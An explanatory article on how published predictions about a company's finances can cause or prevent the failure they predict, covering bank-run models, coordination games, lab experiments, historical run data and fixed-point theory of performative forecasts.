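# Self-fulfilling forecasts: how published predictions about a company's finances can change the outcome they predict

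## What is a self-fulfilling forecast about a company?

A self-fulfilling forecast is a published prediction that causes the outcome it predicts, or at least makes it more likely, because people act on it. In company finance, that outcome is usually failure. For example, an auditor, a credit rating agency or a well-known analyst warns that a company may not last the year. The lenders, investors, suppliers and prepaying customers whose money keeps it going read the warning and start to protect themselves. If enough of them pull out, the company may fail for that reason alone. A warning can also be self-defeating, if it frightens owners and managers into fixing the problem in time.

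The best-known account of the idea is *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton tells an invented story about a bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is doing well until one Wednesday, when depositors start queuing to withdraw their money because of a rumour that it is insolvent. The rumour is false, but no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The queues attract more worried depositors through Wednesday and Thursday, and the bank fails.

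Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", which prompts people to behave in a new way that makes the false belief come true. He stresses that the belief is false at first because he is concerned with the error that follows. If a rumour that a bank is insolvent causes a run that closes it, whoever spread the rumour can cite the closure as proof that he was right from the start, even though the bank would otherwise have survived for years. Astronomical predictions do not have this problem, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

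The requirement that the prediction be false is awkward for companies, though. "The bank is insolvent" was plainly false on that Wednesday morning, but "This company will run out of cash next spring" is usually neither true nor false when it is published, because it depends on what lenders do over the winter. The sociologist Michael Biggs found the same difficulty in other fields. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) therefore refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened and think their belief merely reflected the facts. That seems too strict for finance. A bondholder who sells because he expects a bad report to make other bondholders sell understands the causation, and his selling does just as much damage.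 A forecast about a company can therefore be self-fulfilling even if it isn't false and everyone involved understands its effect.

### How a company fails

A company can be in financial trouble in two ways that people often confuse. It is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. It is illiquid when it cannot pay what is due now, even if its assets exceed its debts. A manufacturer with a factory worth 100 million, debts of 60 million and 2 million in the bank is solvent. But if 10 million of the debt is due on Friday and nobody will lend against the factory before then, it is about to miss a payment.

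British law covers both conditions. Under the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a company counts as unable to pay its debts if it cannot meet them as they fall due, or if its liabilities exceed its assets. In the 2020 text of the Act, a company also counted as unable to pay if it neglected for three weeks a creditor's written demand for an overdue debt of more than £750. For companies, the US Bankruptcy Code uses the word "insolvent" only for the balance-sheet condition. Saavedra and Hopkins, writing for the law firm Weil, quote its test as whether debts exceed property "at fair valuation".

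Outsiders find it hard to value a company fairly. The economist Karl Whelan points out in his banking lecture notes, *Liquidity and Solvency* (2025), that a bank can be insolvent and still publish accounts showing positive equity, because outsiders struggle to judge how many of its borrowers will repay. A start-up whose main assets are software and expectations must be at least as hard to value. Yet lenders want to know whether a company that is short of cash is also insolvent, since a solvent one will probably repay a loan and an insolvent one probably won't. Central banks generally give emergency loans only to firms that are solvent, offer good collateral and pay a penalty rate, according to the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks). An ordinary manufacturer normally can't borrow from a central bank, so its private lenders have to judge its solvency quickly,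 with whatever information they have.

One condition can also turn into the other. Shah, in *In the mind of a stressed borrower*, warns that a shortage of cash can generate insolvency where the financial system is weak. If the manufacturer has to sell its factory within a week, it may get 50 million instead of 100 million, and then it really does owe more than it owns. (Why sensible lenders would all refuse at once is a question for the theory of bank runs.)

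All this matters more because companies mostly roll over their debts, renewing a loan when it falls due or replacing it with a new one. A factory may take twenty years to earn back its cost, while the loan that paid for it lasts five. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) puts company borrowing from bond and syndicated loan markets at about 13.7 trillion dollars in 2025, with 59.5 trillion outstanding at the end of the year. Companies have also been borrowing for shorter periods to avoid high long-term interest rates, so they must go back to lenders more often. In 2025, the share of their new debt with a maturity above ten years was the lowest on record. Technology companies used to be a partial exception because they could pay for most things out of their own earnings, but the OECD expects the cost of AI data centres to make them ever larger borrowers. Young companies that make losses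 depend on outsiders even more directly, because they sell shares to investors, spend the money, and have to sell more.

When the money doesn't come, the first formal event is usually a default, which means breaking a promise to lenders, typically by missing a payment. Default is broader than many readers assume. S&P Global Ratings, one of the large credit rating agencies, also counts deals in which lenders to a distressed company accept less than it originally promised them. In S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), nearly 60% of the 145 corporate defaults of 2024 were distressed exchanges of this kind. (Defaults fell by a further 19% in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*.)

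Bankruptcy is a court process, and it doesn't always close the business either. The U.S. Courts' *Process*, an official guide, explains the two main routes for American companies. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over the company's assets, sells them and pays the creditors. Under Chapter 11, the company ordinarily keeps operating while it works out a plan to repay part of its debts and shed the rest, and for the first 120 days it is usually the only party allowed to propose one. A forecaster who says only that a company "will fail" could therefore mean a renegotiated loan, a reorganisation or a liquidation, which have very different consequences for staff and shareholders.

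### The runway calculation

Forecasts about young companies tend to be about their runway, which is how long their cash will last if they keep spending at the current rate and no new money comes in. For example, a company that has 40 million in cash and spends 30 million a year more than it earns uses up 2.5 million a month, so its runway is 16 months.

Suppose a company has 40 million in cash and spends 30 million a year more than it takes in. A forecast that it will run out of cash in 16 months is arithmetically correct, but it depends almost entirely on the condition that no new money comes in. If investors put in another 30 million, the cash lasts 28 months. If the managers cut the annual gap between spending and income to 20 million, it lasts 24 months. Now suppose that 10 million of the original cash came from a bank loan due in month six. If the bank renews the loan, the company still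 has 16 months; if the bank wants its money back, the company has 12. Customers can shorten this time too. If enough of them hear that the company is in trouble and buy elsewhere, so that the annual gap widens to 40 million, the cash lasts only 12 months even if the bank renews the loan.

"The company has 16 months of cash" is a conditional forecast. It is hard to dispute because it only divides the company's cash by the amount it uses each month, assuming that this rate continues and no new funding arrives. "The company will run out of money in 16 months" is a much stronger claim, because it predicts that the company won't change course and that no investor or lender will step in. Those investors and lenders may read the forecast and react to it. A careful forecaster can sometimes allow for their reaction and still be right, but the division doesn't account for it. The two statements look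 nearly identical in a headline, so it is easy to drop the condition.

### Who makes these forecasts, and what they claim

Rating agencies are the most explicit about what they predict. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines a company's credit rating as a forward-looking opinion about its capacity and willingness to meet its financial commitments as they come due. The highest rating is AAA. A company rated CCC is vulnerable and needs favourable conditions to pay, and at CC the agency considers default virtually certain. The definitions give no numerical probability or date of default for any rating. They also concern payment on time, which for a company that needs to refinance its loans depends partly on whether others keep lending. A rating can be self-fulfilling only if people rely on it. S&P tells readers not to rely on its ratings when making any investment decision, but presumably few investors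 take this legal disclaimer literally.

Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's annual accounts, can issue a going concern opinion, a published statement of substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. The opinion doesn't include a probability of failure. It carries weight because the auditor has seen the company's books.

Analysts at investment banks publish estimates of a company's profits, cash flow and share value. They seldom predict a collapse outright. They are more likely to show a funding gap as a line in a spreadsheet, which gives the amount the company will need by a certain year. Other people then write alarming headlines about it.

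Short sellers profit if a share price falls, even if the company doesn't fail. They claim that the price is too high, sometimes alleging that the accounts are wrong. One source of false beliefs on Biggs's list is that somebody stands to gain from spreading them, which applies to short sellers. But the same profit gives them a reason to uncover real fraud that nobody else is looking for, so their interest in the outcome doesn't show whether they are right.

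Journalists mostly claim to report facts, for example that a company is in talks with its banks or has stopped paying a supplier. Such a report can set off the same reaction as a prediction, even if it is true and contains no prediction. Newsletter writers have the most freedom, because they can name a company and a date without any professional standard for what the prediction means. Readers have little besides the writer's reputation to judge the prediction by.

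### Three readings of a collapse

If a forecaster publishes a warning in January and the company fails in September, there are three possible explanations, and a list of failed companies isn't enough to tell them apart. The first is that the company would have failed in September anyway, and the forecaster saw it coming. The second is that the forecast caused the failure. The lenders would have renewed their loans and the company would have carried on, but the warning changed their minds. Millingville's bank fails in this way. The third is that the company was already failing, and the forecast made the failure earlier or larger. Without the warning, it might have lasted another year, or come out of Chapter 11 as a smaller company instead of selling everything at once for whatever it could get.

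Suppose a company has a 30% chance of failing within a year if nobody publishes anything, and a 50% chance once a warning is out. The extra 20 percentage points are the inducement effect, the part of the failure risk that comes from publication itself. If a hundred such companies received the warning, about fifty would fail. About thirty of those would have failed anyway, and the warning would have caused the other twenty to fail, assuming it rescued none. There is no obvious way to tell which group a particular failed company belongs to.

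Biggs acknowledges that in practice even the people involved can't tell whether a belief created the facts or followed them. Researchers can't realistically settle the question by experiment, because they would have to publish bankruptcy warnings about randomly chosen companies. Economic historians have instead asked whether a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks predict its failure, and have treated self-fulfilment as a possible explanation for the failures that these don't predict.

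Their results give little support to Merton's story. Runs did hit sound banks. In the American panic of 1893, the banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from the banks that came through unscathed. But in studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Biggs places Merton's bank, the banks that failed were already different from the ones that survived, and he finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. His explanation is that large depositors knew more about the banks' condition and kept their money in the good ones. This is decent evidence that when a bank failed after a run, it would often have failed anyway. It is weaker evidence that runs don't hasten failure, because a run can make a doomed bank fail sooner and with larger losses.

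Counting the forecasts that came true doesn't help much either. According to S&P Global Ratings, 91.7% of the companies that started 2024 with a rating and defaulted that year had fallen to CCC+ or below before they defaulted. The agency evidently anticipated most of these defaults, but the percentage doesn't show whether any of the companies would have survived with a better rating.

A forecast can also help prevent the failure it warns of. Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy" and mentions it only in a footnote. For example, a forecast that a company has a 30% chance of failing might alarm the owners into putting in more money, push managers to cut spending they had defended for years, and persuade banks to extend their loans rather than force a fire sale. If these responses reduce the chance of failure to 10% and the company survives, the forecast may look wrong. But the company's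 survival doesn't prove that the warning was mistaken, or that it worked, since the company had a 70% chance of surviving without it.

### Reflexivity

Merton's prophecy runs in one direction, from a belief to an event, but the investor George Soros describes a two-way process, reflexivity, in which beliefs about a company change its real situation and the changed situation then changes the beliefs. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, starts from the fact that people in a market are trying both to understand the situation and to turn it to their own advantage. A share price can therefore change a company's prospects as well as reflect them. A company with an inflated share price can sell new shares at a high price and so raise its earnings per share, which makes the share price look justified, at least for a while. The same loop presumably runs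 downwards, when a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and so weakens the company. Other loops are self-correcting and bring beliefs back towards the facts. Reflexivity is broader than Merton's idea because it covers optimism as easily as panic, needs no published prediction, and doesn't require the belief to come true in the end. In a boom, the belief reinforces itself for years and then turns out to be wrong. Soros names Merton among the people who noticed parts of this before he did. He also admits that nobody has analysed these feedback loops rigorously, and that much depends on whether anyone can model them properly.

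## How can a prediction make a sound company fail?

Lenders can all refuse to renew their loans to a solvent company only because each expects the others to refuse. A prediction of failure can therefore make the company fail by convincing each lender that the others won't renew, even if nobody thinks the business is bad. Economists first worked this out for banks.

### Two outcomes for the same bank

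*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of a bank run. In the model, each depositor puts one unit of money into a bank, which invests it. The investment safely returns more than one unit if left alone for two periods, but only the original unit if the bank stops it after one. Some depositors find out after the first period that they need their money at once, while others can wait, and the bank can't tell which are which. So it lets anyone withdraw early and get slightly more than one unit. Depositors like this because it insures them against an urgent need for cash.

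It also means the bank has promised more than it could raise quickly. Say it has 100 depositors and promises 1.10 to anyone who withdraws early. If 25 withdraw early, there is no problem. If all 100 do, the bank has to stop every investment, which raises only 100, so it runs out of money after paying about 90 depositors.

Such a bank has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no depositor could do better by changing only their own behaviour. In one, only the people who need cash withdraw, and those who wait get a good return. In the other, everyone withdraws, because even depositors who don't need cash would get nothing if they waited. The bank's investments are the same in both cases.

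The model does not determine which of the two will happen. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that it could depend on almost anything that all the depositors see, such as a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, "a negative government forecast", or even sunspots. (Economists now use "sunspot" for any public event that changes what people do without affecting the business itself.) They also show that a bank can remove the bad equilibrium by committing to stop paying out after a certain share of deposits has been withdrawn. Patient depositors then know that their money will still be there, so they have no reason to run. Government deposit insurance has the same effect.

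At the end of the paper, Diamond and Dybvig extend the argument to any firm whose debts fall due faster than it can sell its assets. If one holder of a firm's short-term bonds expects all the others to refuse to renew their loans, his best response may be to refuse too, even when the firm would be solvent if everyone renewed. Diamond and Dybvig compare bankruptcy protection, which holds creditors off, to a bank's suspension of withdrawals.

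### A company with 100 lenders

Suppose a company owes 100 lenders 1 each today. Any lender who rolls over the loan will get 1.06 next year instead. The company's only asset is a half-finished plant, which will be worth 120 next year but would fetch only 70 if sold today. The company is sound, because if all the lenders roll over, it can pay them 106 out of the 120 and leave 14 for its owners.

Now suppose that n lenders want their money today. The company has no spare cash, so it has to sell part of the plant. The whole plant would fetch 70, so raising n means selling a fraction n/70 of it. Next year the rest will be worth 120(1 − n/70), and the company will owe 1.06(100 − n) to the lenders who stayed. It survives only if

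120(1 − n/70) ≥ 1.06(100 − n).

Each lender who leaves costs the company 120/70, or about 1.71, of next year's assets but reduces next year's debt by only 1.06. The difference of about 0.65 comes out of the 14 that the owners would have kept. Dividing 14 by 0.65 gives a little over 21, so the company can survive losing 21 lenders but not 22.

| Lenders who leave | Value of the remaining assets next year | Debt to those who stay | What each of them gets |
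|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120.0 | 106.0 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 102.9 | 95.4 | 1.06 |
| 21 | 84.0 | 83.7 | 1.06 |
| 22 | 82.3 | 82.7 | 1.05 |
| 28 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 34.3 | 53.0 | 0.69 |
| 70 | 0 | 31.8 | 0 |

A lender who leaves gets 1, as long as no more than 70 leave. If she expects everyone else to stay, staying gives her 1.06, so she stays. If she expects 50 others to leave, staying gives her only 0.69, so she leaves. The turning point is 28 departures. This is slightly after the point at which the company fails, because a company that only just defaults still repays its lenders nearly everything. If legal fees and delay after a default use up 6% of what is left, the gap between the two points disappears, and she should leave as soon as she expects 22 others to go.

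A lender can work all this out, know for certain that the plant will be worth 120, and still be right to withdraw her money. If all 100 lenders could meet, they could agree to leave their money in, and signing would be in everyone's interest. Companies that borrow from three banks can sometimes arrange this by telephone. This is much harder for a company with hundreds of bondholders who don't know each other.

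### Why publication matters more than private doubt

Suppose each of the 100 lenders hears a worrying story about the plant from a different former employee. Each is now a bit nervous but, as far as each one knows, the other 99 are calm. Most will probably renew. Then a newspaper prints the story. The lenders learn nothing new about the plant, but each one now knows that the others have read the story and know that everyone else has too. Economists call this common knowledge. Because each lender's best decision depends on what the others will do, common knowledge of the story can change the decision even of a lender who thinks the story is nonsense.

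Some evidence from advertising suggests that this matters in practice. The economist Michael Chwe found that advertisers pay more per viewer for the Super Bowl than for smaller audiences, and that those who pay this premium sell things people want partly because other people have them, such as a type of computer. Battery makers have no such reason to pay it. Morris and Shin (2000) cite his result in *Global Games*, a survey of their own and related models, and add that briefing hundreds of investors on one conference call moves markets more than giving each of them the same briefing separately.

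Diamond and Dybvig's model can't be used to predict when a run will happen, which limits its value for studying the effect of a forecast. Morris and Shin trace this to the unrealistic assumption that everyone knows exactly the same facts and is certain what everyone else will do. If each lender instead sees the company's condition with a small error that differs from everyone else's, the model can have one equilibrium instead of two.

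In their model of debt, a lender who renews gets 1 if the company's project succeeds and nothing if it fails. A lender who refuses takes collateral worth, say, 0.5. The project has a strength between 0 and 1, and it fails if the share of lenders who refuse is greater than its strength, so a project of strength 0.4 survives unless more than 40% refuse. A lender whose private estimate of the strength puts him exactly on the borderline between renewing and refusing doesn't know whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than his, so to him every share of refusals, from none to all, is equally likely. A project of strength 0.4 then has a 40% chance of success, which makes renewing worth 0.4 to him, less than the collateral, so he refuses. The tipping point is a strength of 0.5. If the private estimates are accurate enough, all projects below it fail and all those above it survive.

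A project of strength 0.4 is sound, meaning it would succeed if every lender renewed. So panic still destroys sound companies in this model, but only the weaker ones, and an outsider could in principle predict which. Oddly, the model also implies that better collateral can make debt less valuable, because it protects the lender if things go wrong but also makes the other lenders quicker to leave.

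Under the same rule, a lender to the 100-lender company who thinks every number of departures is equally likely expects about 0.56 from staying and 0.95 from leaving, and so leaves. Real lenders renew loans like these all the time, presumably because they have all seen one another renew in past years and expect it to continue. A prominent forecast of failure can replace that shared expectation with one that many lenders will leave.

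Morris and Shin published the full debt model in 2004 as *Coordination Risk and the Price of Debt*. They use it to explain why risky bonds pay higher interest than Robert C. Merton's standard pricing model implies. Bad public news about a shaky company makes investors more pessimistic about the company and about whether other investors will keep lending to it.

### How precise does a forecast have to be?

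Public information can also bring back the situation with several equilibria. Morris and Shin derive the exact condition for a simpler game, in which staying in pays θ − 1 + l. Here θ is the company's strength and l is the share of investors who stay, and leaving pays nothing. Everyone sees the same public estimate of θ, whose error has a standard deviation of τ. Each investor also has a private estimate, whose error has a standard deviation of σ. There is only one equilibrium if

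(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π,

where 2π is about 6.3. Above that, several equilibria are possible for some values of the public estimate.

Suppose the public and private errors are both 0.5. The left-hand side is about 2.7, so there is one equilibrium. If an analyst then publishes a better estimate that cuts the public error to 0.25, the left-hand side rises to about 53, and a second equilibrium becomes possible. Investors' private errors would have to fall to just under 0.2 to guarantee a single equilibrium again. So a vague rumour is less likely to create a second equilibrium than a precise forecast that everyone reads and trusts, and detailed private research by lenders makes a second equilibrium less likely.

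Public information has extra weight even when there is only one equilibrium. If the public and private estimates both have an error of 0.5, an investor who cared only about the company would weight them equally. But investors also care what the others will do, so to offset a change in the public estimate, an investor's private estimate may need to change nearly five times as much. This effect is strongest just before a second equilibrium appears.

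Nobody can observe σ and τ for a real company. Market prices are a further complication because everyone can see them. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list among the criticisms of their approach that a price can act as a shared signal and restore several equilibria. If a forecast lowers the price of a company's bonds, lenders who never read the forecast will still see the price.

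### Runs in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can keep the business the same and change only the forecast. In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) had groups of ten people play a bank-run game for 50 paid rounds. In each round, players chose whether to withdraw a deposit or wait for a larger payment that depended on enough others waiting. Before choosing, they all saw the same forecast on screen of whether many or few people would withdraw. A computer generated the forecasts at random, and the experimenters told the players this in the instructions.

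The effect depended on how many players had to wait for waiting to be the better choice. When 20% was enough, the groups ignored the forecasts and nearly everyone waited. When it took 90%, nearly everyone withdrew whatever the forecast. But when it took 70%, about five more people out of ten withdrew after a forecast of many withdrawals than after a forecast of few. Four of the six groups in that version followed the random forecasts to the end, and the other two followed them for a while before settling into a permanent run. In the example above, waiting is the better choice if at least 72 of the 100 lenders wait, which is very close to the 70% threshold at which the random forecasts had the most effect.

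Larger groups can be more prone to runs. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people, some in groups of ten and others in groups of 78 to 90. When waiting needed 70% support, all eight large groups ended in a run, though one followed the forecasts for most of the session first. Of the twelve small groups, five ended in a run, five ended up waiting, and two ended up following the forecasts. In the first paid round, large and small groups had been about equally willing to withdraw. When waiting needed only 50% support, all ten groups waited, whatever their size.

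If large groups of lenders run without a forecast, publishing one makes no difference, and the company was in trouble from the day it took on so many lenders. However, the players knew that the forecasts were worthless, and real lenders might give more weight to a rating agency or a famous analyst. On the other hand, the design encouraged players to follow the forecasts, because the practice rounds in both experiments used pre-arranged withdrawals that mostly matched them. The experiments show that a public forecast with no information in it can start a run, but they provide little evidence of how often real forecasts do.

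### The slower routes

Most companies don't face a sudden rush of creditors demanding repayment, because their loans fall due on fixed dates. A damaging forecast can still hurt them gradually in several other ways. Economists study these as the real effects of financial markets, meaning the ways the price of a company's shares or debt changes what the company can do.

First, new borrowing becomes more expensive. If all 100 lenders are willing to stay but want 15% interest instead of 6%, the company will owe 115 next year and have 120 to pay it with. It is still solvent, but it can now survive losing only 8 lenders rather than 21. At 21% it will owe 121 and fail even if every lender stays. Some loan contracts contain rating triggers, which automatically raise the cost of the loan when a credit rating falls.

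Companies that raise money by selling shares depend on the share price in the same way. Suppose a start-up needs 30 million to finish its product. If investors value it at 270 million before the new money, their 30 million buys 10% of the company. If a gloomy forecast cuts that valuation to 60 million, it buys a third. If the valuation falls far enough, the existing owners refuse to sell, or the new investors wait to see who else is coming in. Half of the money is no use to a company that needs all of it to finish, so each investor's decision depends on the others', as it does for the lenders, and the company can fail without anyone withdrawing money.

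Suppliers that let a customer pay later are also lenders. A company that buys 60 million of parts a year and pays after two months is in effect borrowing 10 million from its suppliers. If they read that the company may go bust and they ask for cash on delivery, it has to find that 10 million at once. This would shorten the runway of the company with 40 million in the bank from 16 months to 12.

Customers leave if they need the company to be around later, for example to honour a warranty or update software, but a bakery's customers have little reason to. Staff have similar worries, especially if the company pays them partly in shares, and those with the best offers elsewhere are likely to go first. Losing customers or staff makes the business itself less valuable, so the forecast becomes more accurate about the fundamentals as well as the cash. These losses are the hardest to attribute to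 a forecast, because customers and staff also leave companies that are getting worse for other reasons.

There is better evidence that losing finance harms companies. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, cite Chodorow-Reich's finding that firms that depended on weak banks lost substantial numbers of jobs in the 2008–09 crisis. They also cite Frydman, Hilt and Zhou's finding that, in the panic of 1907, companies connected to trust companies that had suffered runs cut their investment and dividends. In both cases the trouble started with the lenders, so the borrowers' own prospects are unlikely to explain the cuts.

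### Which companies are exposed

Changing one number at a time in the 100-lender example shows what the company's survival depends on. If only 20 of the loans fell due this year and the other lenders could not leave, the company would survive whatever anyone believed, because it takes 22 departures to sink it. If the plant would fetch 90 today instead of 70, the company could survive losing 51 lenders. If the plant would fetch 100, the company could repay every lender immediately, so none would have a reason to hurry.

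Stronger fundamentals also let the company survive losing more lenders. It could lose 40 if its assets were worth 150 next year, but only 4 if they were worth 108.

The most exposed companies have debt due soon and assets that are hard to sell quickly at a good price, or they spend more than they earn and regularly need new money. Examples are a finance company funded by three-month loans and a loss-making start-up with specialised equipment. A profitable company with cash in the bank and ten-year bonds is at little risk from a forecast. Its bondholders may panic and sell at low prices, but this doesn't affect the company's cash until it has to refinance. Contracts can also protect weaker companies. Diamond and Dybvig point out that companies that issue short-term commercial paper often need a bank credit line large enough to repay it all. The credit line protects them only if the bank has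 committed to lend.

### Do runs mostly hit firms that were failing anyway?

Critics accept that a prediction can make a sound company fail but doubt that this happens often. The studies of the 1930s that Biggs reviewed mostly support them, although Arifovic and Jiang note that the economists Calomiris and Mason found a large increase in failures in early 1933 that fundamentals didn't explain.

The broadest evidence comes from *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, about 37,000 banks and over 5,000 failures according to the Richmond Fed. Simple measures from published accounts predicted failure well, and years of losses usually came before it. So little was recovered from failed banks' assets that most of those banks were probably already insolvent. In MIT's *The flawed fundamentals of failing banks*, Verner said that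 runs are more the last stage in the failure of weak banks.

The recovery argument has a weakness, because a run can lower the price the assets sell for. If all 100 lenders in the example left at once, they would recover 70 out of 100, and an investigator might conclude that the company had been insolvent before the run. A study of failed banks also leaves out every bank that survived a run.

Correia and colleagues dealt with that second problem by having language models read historical newspapers. This gave them 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934, including runs that didn't end in failure. They found that a run raised a bank's chance of failing within the year by 38 percentage points on average. In the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while hardly any of those in the strongest tenth did.

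The closest thing in the data to a false forecast is a set of 53 bank runs that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. In one sense these runs are better evidence than the rest, because they struck more or less at random. Only 11% of them, about six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. So a groundless rumour did not normally cause a sound bank to fail, though six failures are too few to show how often a rumour brought down a weak bank that would otherwise have recovered. Among banks that survived a run of any kind, deposits and loans each shrank by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets. The contraction lasted more than four years, but it was small for strong banks.

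This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the story, in which a rumour can make any bank fail at any moment. It fits much better with Morris and Shin's version, in which the weaker of the sound companies fail. But it is less conclusive for forecasts about ordinary companies. One reason is that the measure of weakness includes heavy reliance on funding other than deposits, which the researchers acknowledge is a sign of liquidity risk as well as of losses. A bank could therefore look weak partly because it was vulnerable to a run.

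Sound banks also survived by means that other companies mostly lack. In 28% of the runs that didn't end in failure, the bank closed temporarily and then reopened, often after an examination had shown that it was solvent. Others borrowed from rival banks or got new money from their owners. A manufacturer can also ask its owners for money, but if it stops paying its lenders, it defaults. But its lenders can't all demand repayment at once, because most of their loans aren't due yet.

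Even in the weakest tenth of banks, about four in ten of those that suffered a run survived it. A forecast is most likely to change the outcome for companies like these, which are weak enough to frighten their lenders but might still recover if the lenders stayed.

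## Can a public forecast still be correct?

Publishing a forecast of default can change the risk it estimates. For example, an estimate of 60% that is correct while private may become wrong once people read it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause activity that made it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, reports that he saw this as a problem for forecasts about society in general, but not for forecasts of natural events.

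Correcting a forecast for readers' reactions may not make it accurate, because readers will react to the corrected number too. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of defaulting if nobody publishes a forecast. The worse the published forecast is, the more money its owners put in, so that each percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the risk falls to 30%. If she publishes 30% instead, the owners put in less and the risk is 45%. If she publishes 45%, the risk is 37.5%. According to Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, this infinite regress first led people to think that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences.

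### The replies of 1954

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani had answered Morgenstern eleven years earlier, in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon gave a similar answer the same year, in a paper on elections. They proposed that the forecaster look directly for a number that will be right after people have reacted to it. In the example, that number is 40%. If she publishes it, the owners put in enough money to cut the risk from 60% to 40%, and she is right.

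If a forecaster publishes a probability of default f, g(f) is the true probability after readers have seen f and acted on it. A forecast is a fixed point if g(f) = f. In the example, g(f) is 60% minus half of f, so 40% is the only fixed point.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that there is always at least one fixed point if g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. For a forecast of a single number, this can be shown on a square graph, with the published forecast along the bottom from 0 to 100% and the resulting risk up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve for g starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, because a risk can't be less than 0. It ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal, because a risk can't be more than 100%. Since g is continuous, the curve has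 no breaks, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

The proof also requires the predicted quantity to have an upper and a lower limit, as a probability does. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about the price of a commodity, and Simon about voters who rally to the leading candidate or to the underdog. All three assumed that the forecaster could make a correct private prediction, and asked only whether publishing it would add any difficulty.

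John Muth drew on this result in 1961 for his theory of rational expectations, in which people's forecasts match, on average, the economic model's own predictions. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, object that the 1954 papers showed only that feedback might not make a forecast wrong, whereas Muth's theory assumed that it didn't. They add that Modigliani and Simon both had a low opinion of rational expectations.

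### One company with three correct forecasts

The owners in the first example make the forecast self-defeating, but lenders usually make it self-fulfilling, because a worse forecast gives each of them more reason to leave. Suppose lenders ignore any forecast up to 20%, so the true risk stays at 5%. Above 20% they start to leave, and the risk rises in a straight line to 80% at a forecast of 60%. It stays at 80% for higher forecasts, because everyone who is going to leave has left.

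| Published forecast | True risk after publication |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 37.1% | 37.1% |
| 40% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% |

Two of the fixed points are at 5% and 80%. On the sloping part, the risk rises 75 points as the forecast rises 40, so each extra point of forecast adds 1.875 points of risk. The third fixed point is where 5 + 1.875(f − 20) = f, at about 37%.

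One forecaster could publish a 5% risk of default and another 80%, and each would be right if hers were the only forecast. This could happen even if they agreed on every fact about the business, because the true risk depends on which forecast the lenders read. The difference between their forecasts therefore wouldn't show which of them understands the company better.

A forecaster can even have a perfect record because her forecasts help cause the defaults they predict. Companies in a group might each have a 5% risk of default if nobody publishes a forecast, but an 80% risk once she publishes a forecast of 80%. If she publishes that forecast for all of them, about 80% will default, as she predicted, and her forecasts will have caused 75 of those 80 percentage points.

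The forecast of 37% is correct in the same sense but much more fragile. If the forecaster publishes 40% instead, the risk is 42.5%. Updating the forecast to 42.5% raises the risk to 47%, and further updates raise it to 56%, 72% and finally 80%. If she starts at 35%, the updates lower it to 5%. A forecaster who keeps revising will settle on 37% only if she hits it exactly, so the forecasts seen in practice are more likely to be 5% or 80%.

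*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a newspaper's prediction of a bank run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If a change in the forecast always changes the outcome by a smaller amount, there can be only one fixed point, and repeated revision leads to it. In the example with the owners, the forecasts of 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5% close in on 40%. The problem of multiple fixed points later arose in macroeconomics. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) traces the multiple solutions of rational-expectations models back to Grunberg and Modigliani's use of fixed points.

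### A company with no correct forecast

Suppose a company has a 60% chance of defaulting unless somebody rescues it, and a 10% chance if somebody does. The rescuer acts only if the published forecast is above 50%, so g is 60% for any forecast up to 50% and 10% for any higher forecast. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the rescue comes and the risk is 10%. If she publishes 10%, no rescue comes and the risk is 60%. Every other forecast is also wrong. The closest she can get is 50%, which is 10 points too low and leaves the company without a rescue.

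Real warnings can work like this because many responses to them are all or nothing. Shareholders may refuse to approve a share issue that dilutes their holdings until the alternative looks worse. A minister can't easily defend spending public money on a company that will probably survive, so a state rescue usually comes only when failure looks likely. Spending cuts can be more gradual, but managers often put off the painful ones until someone forces the decision. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) describes an everyday case in which managers ignore a sales forecast until it falls well short of their target, then offer discounts or spend more on marketing.

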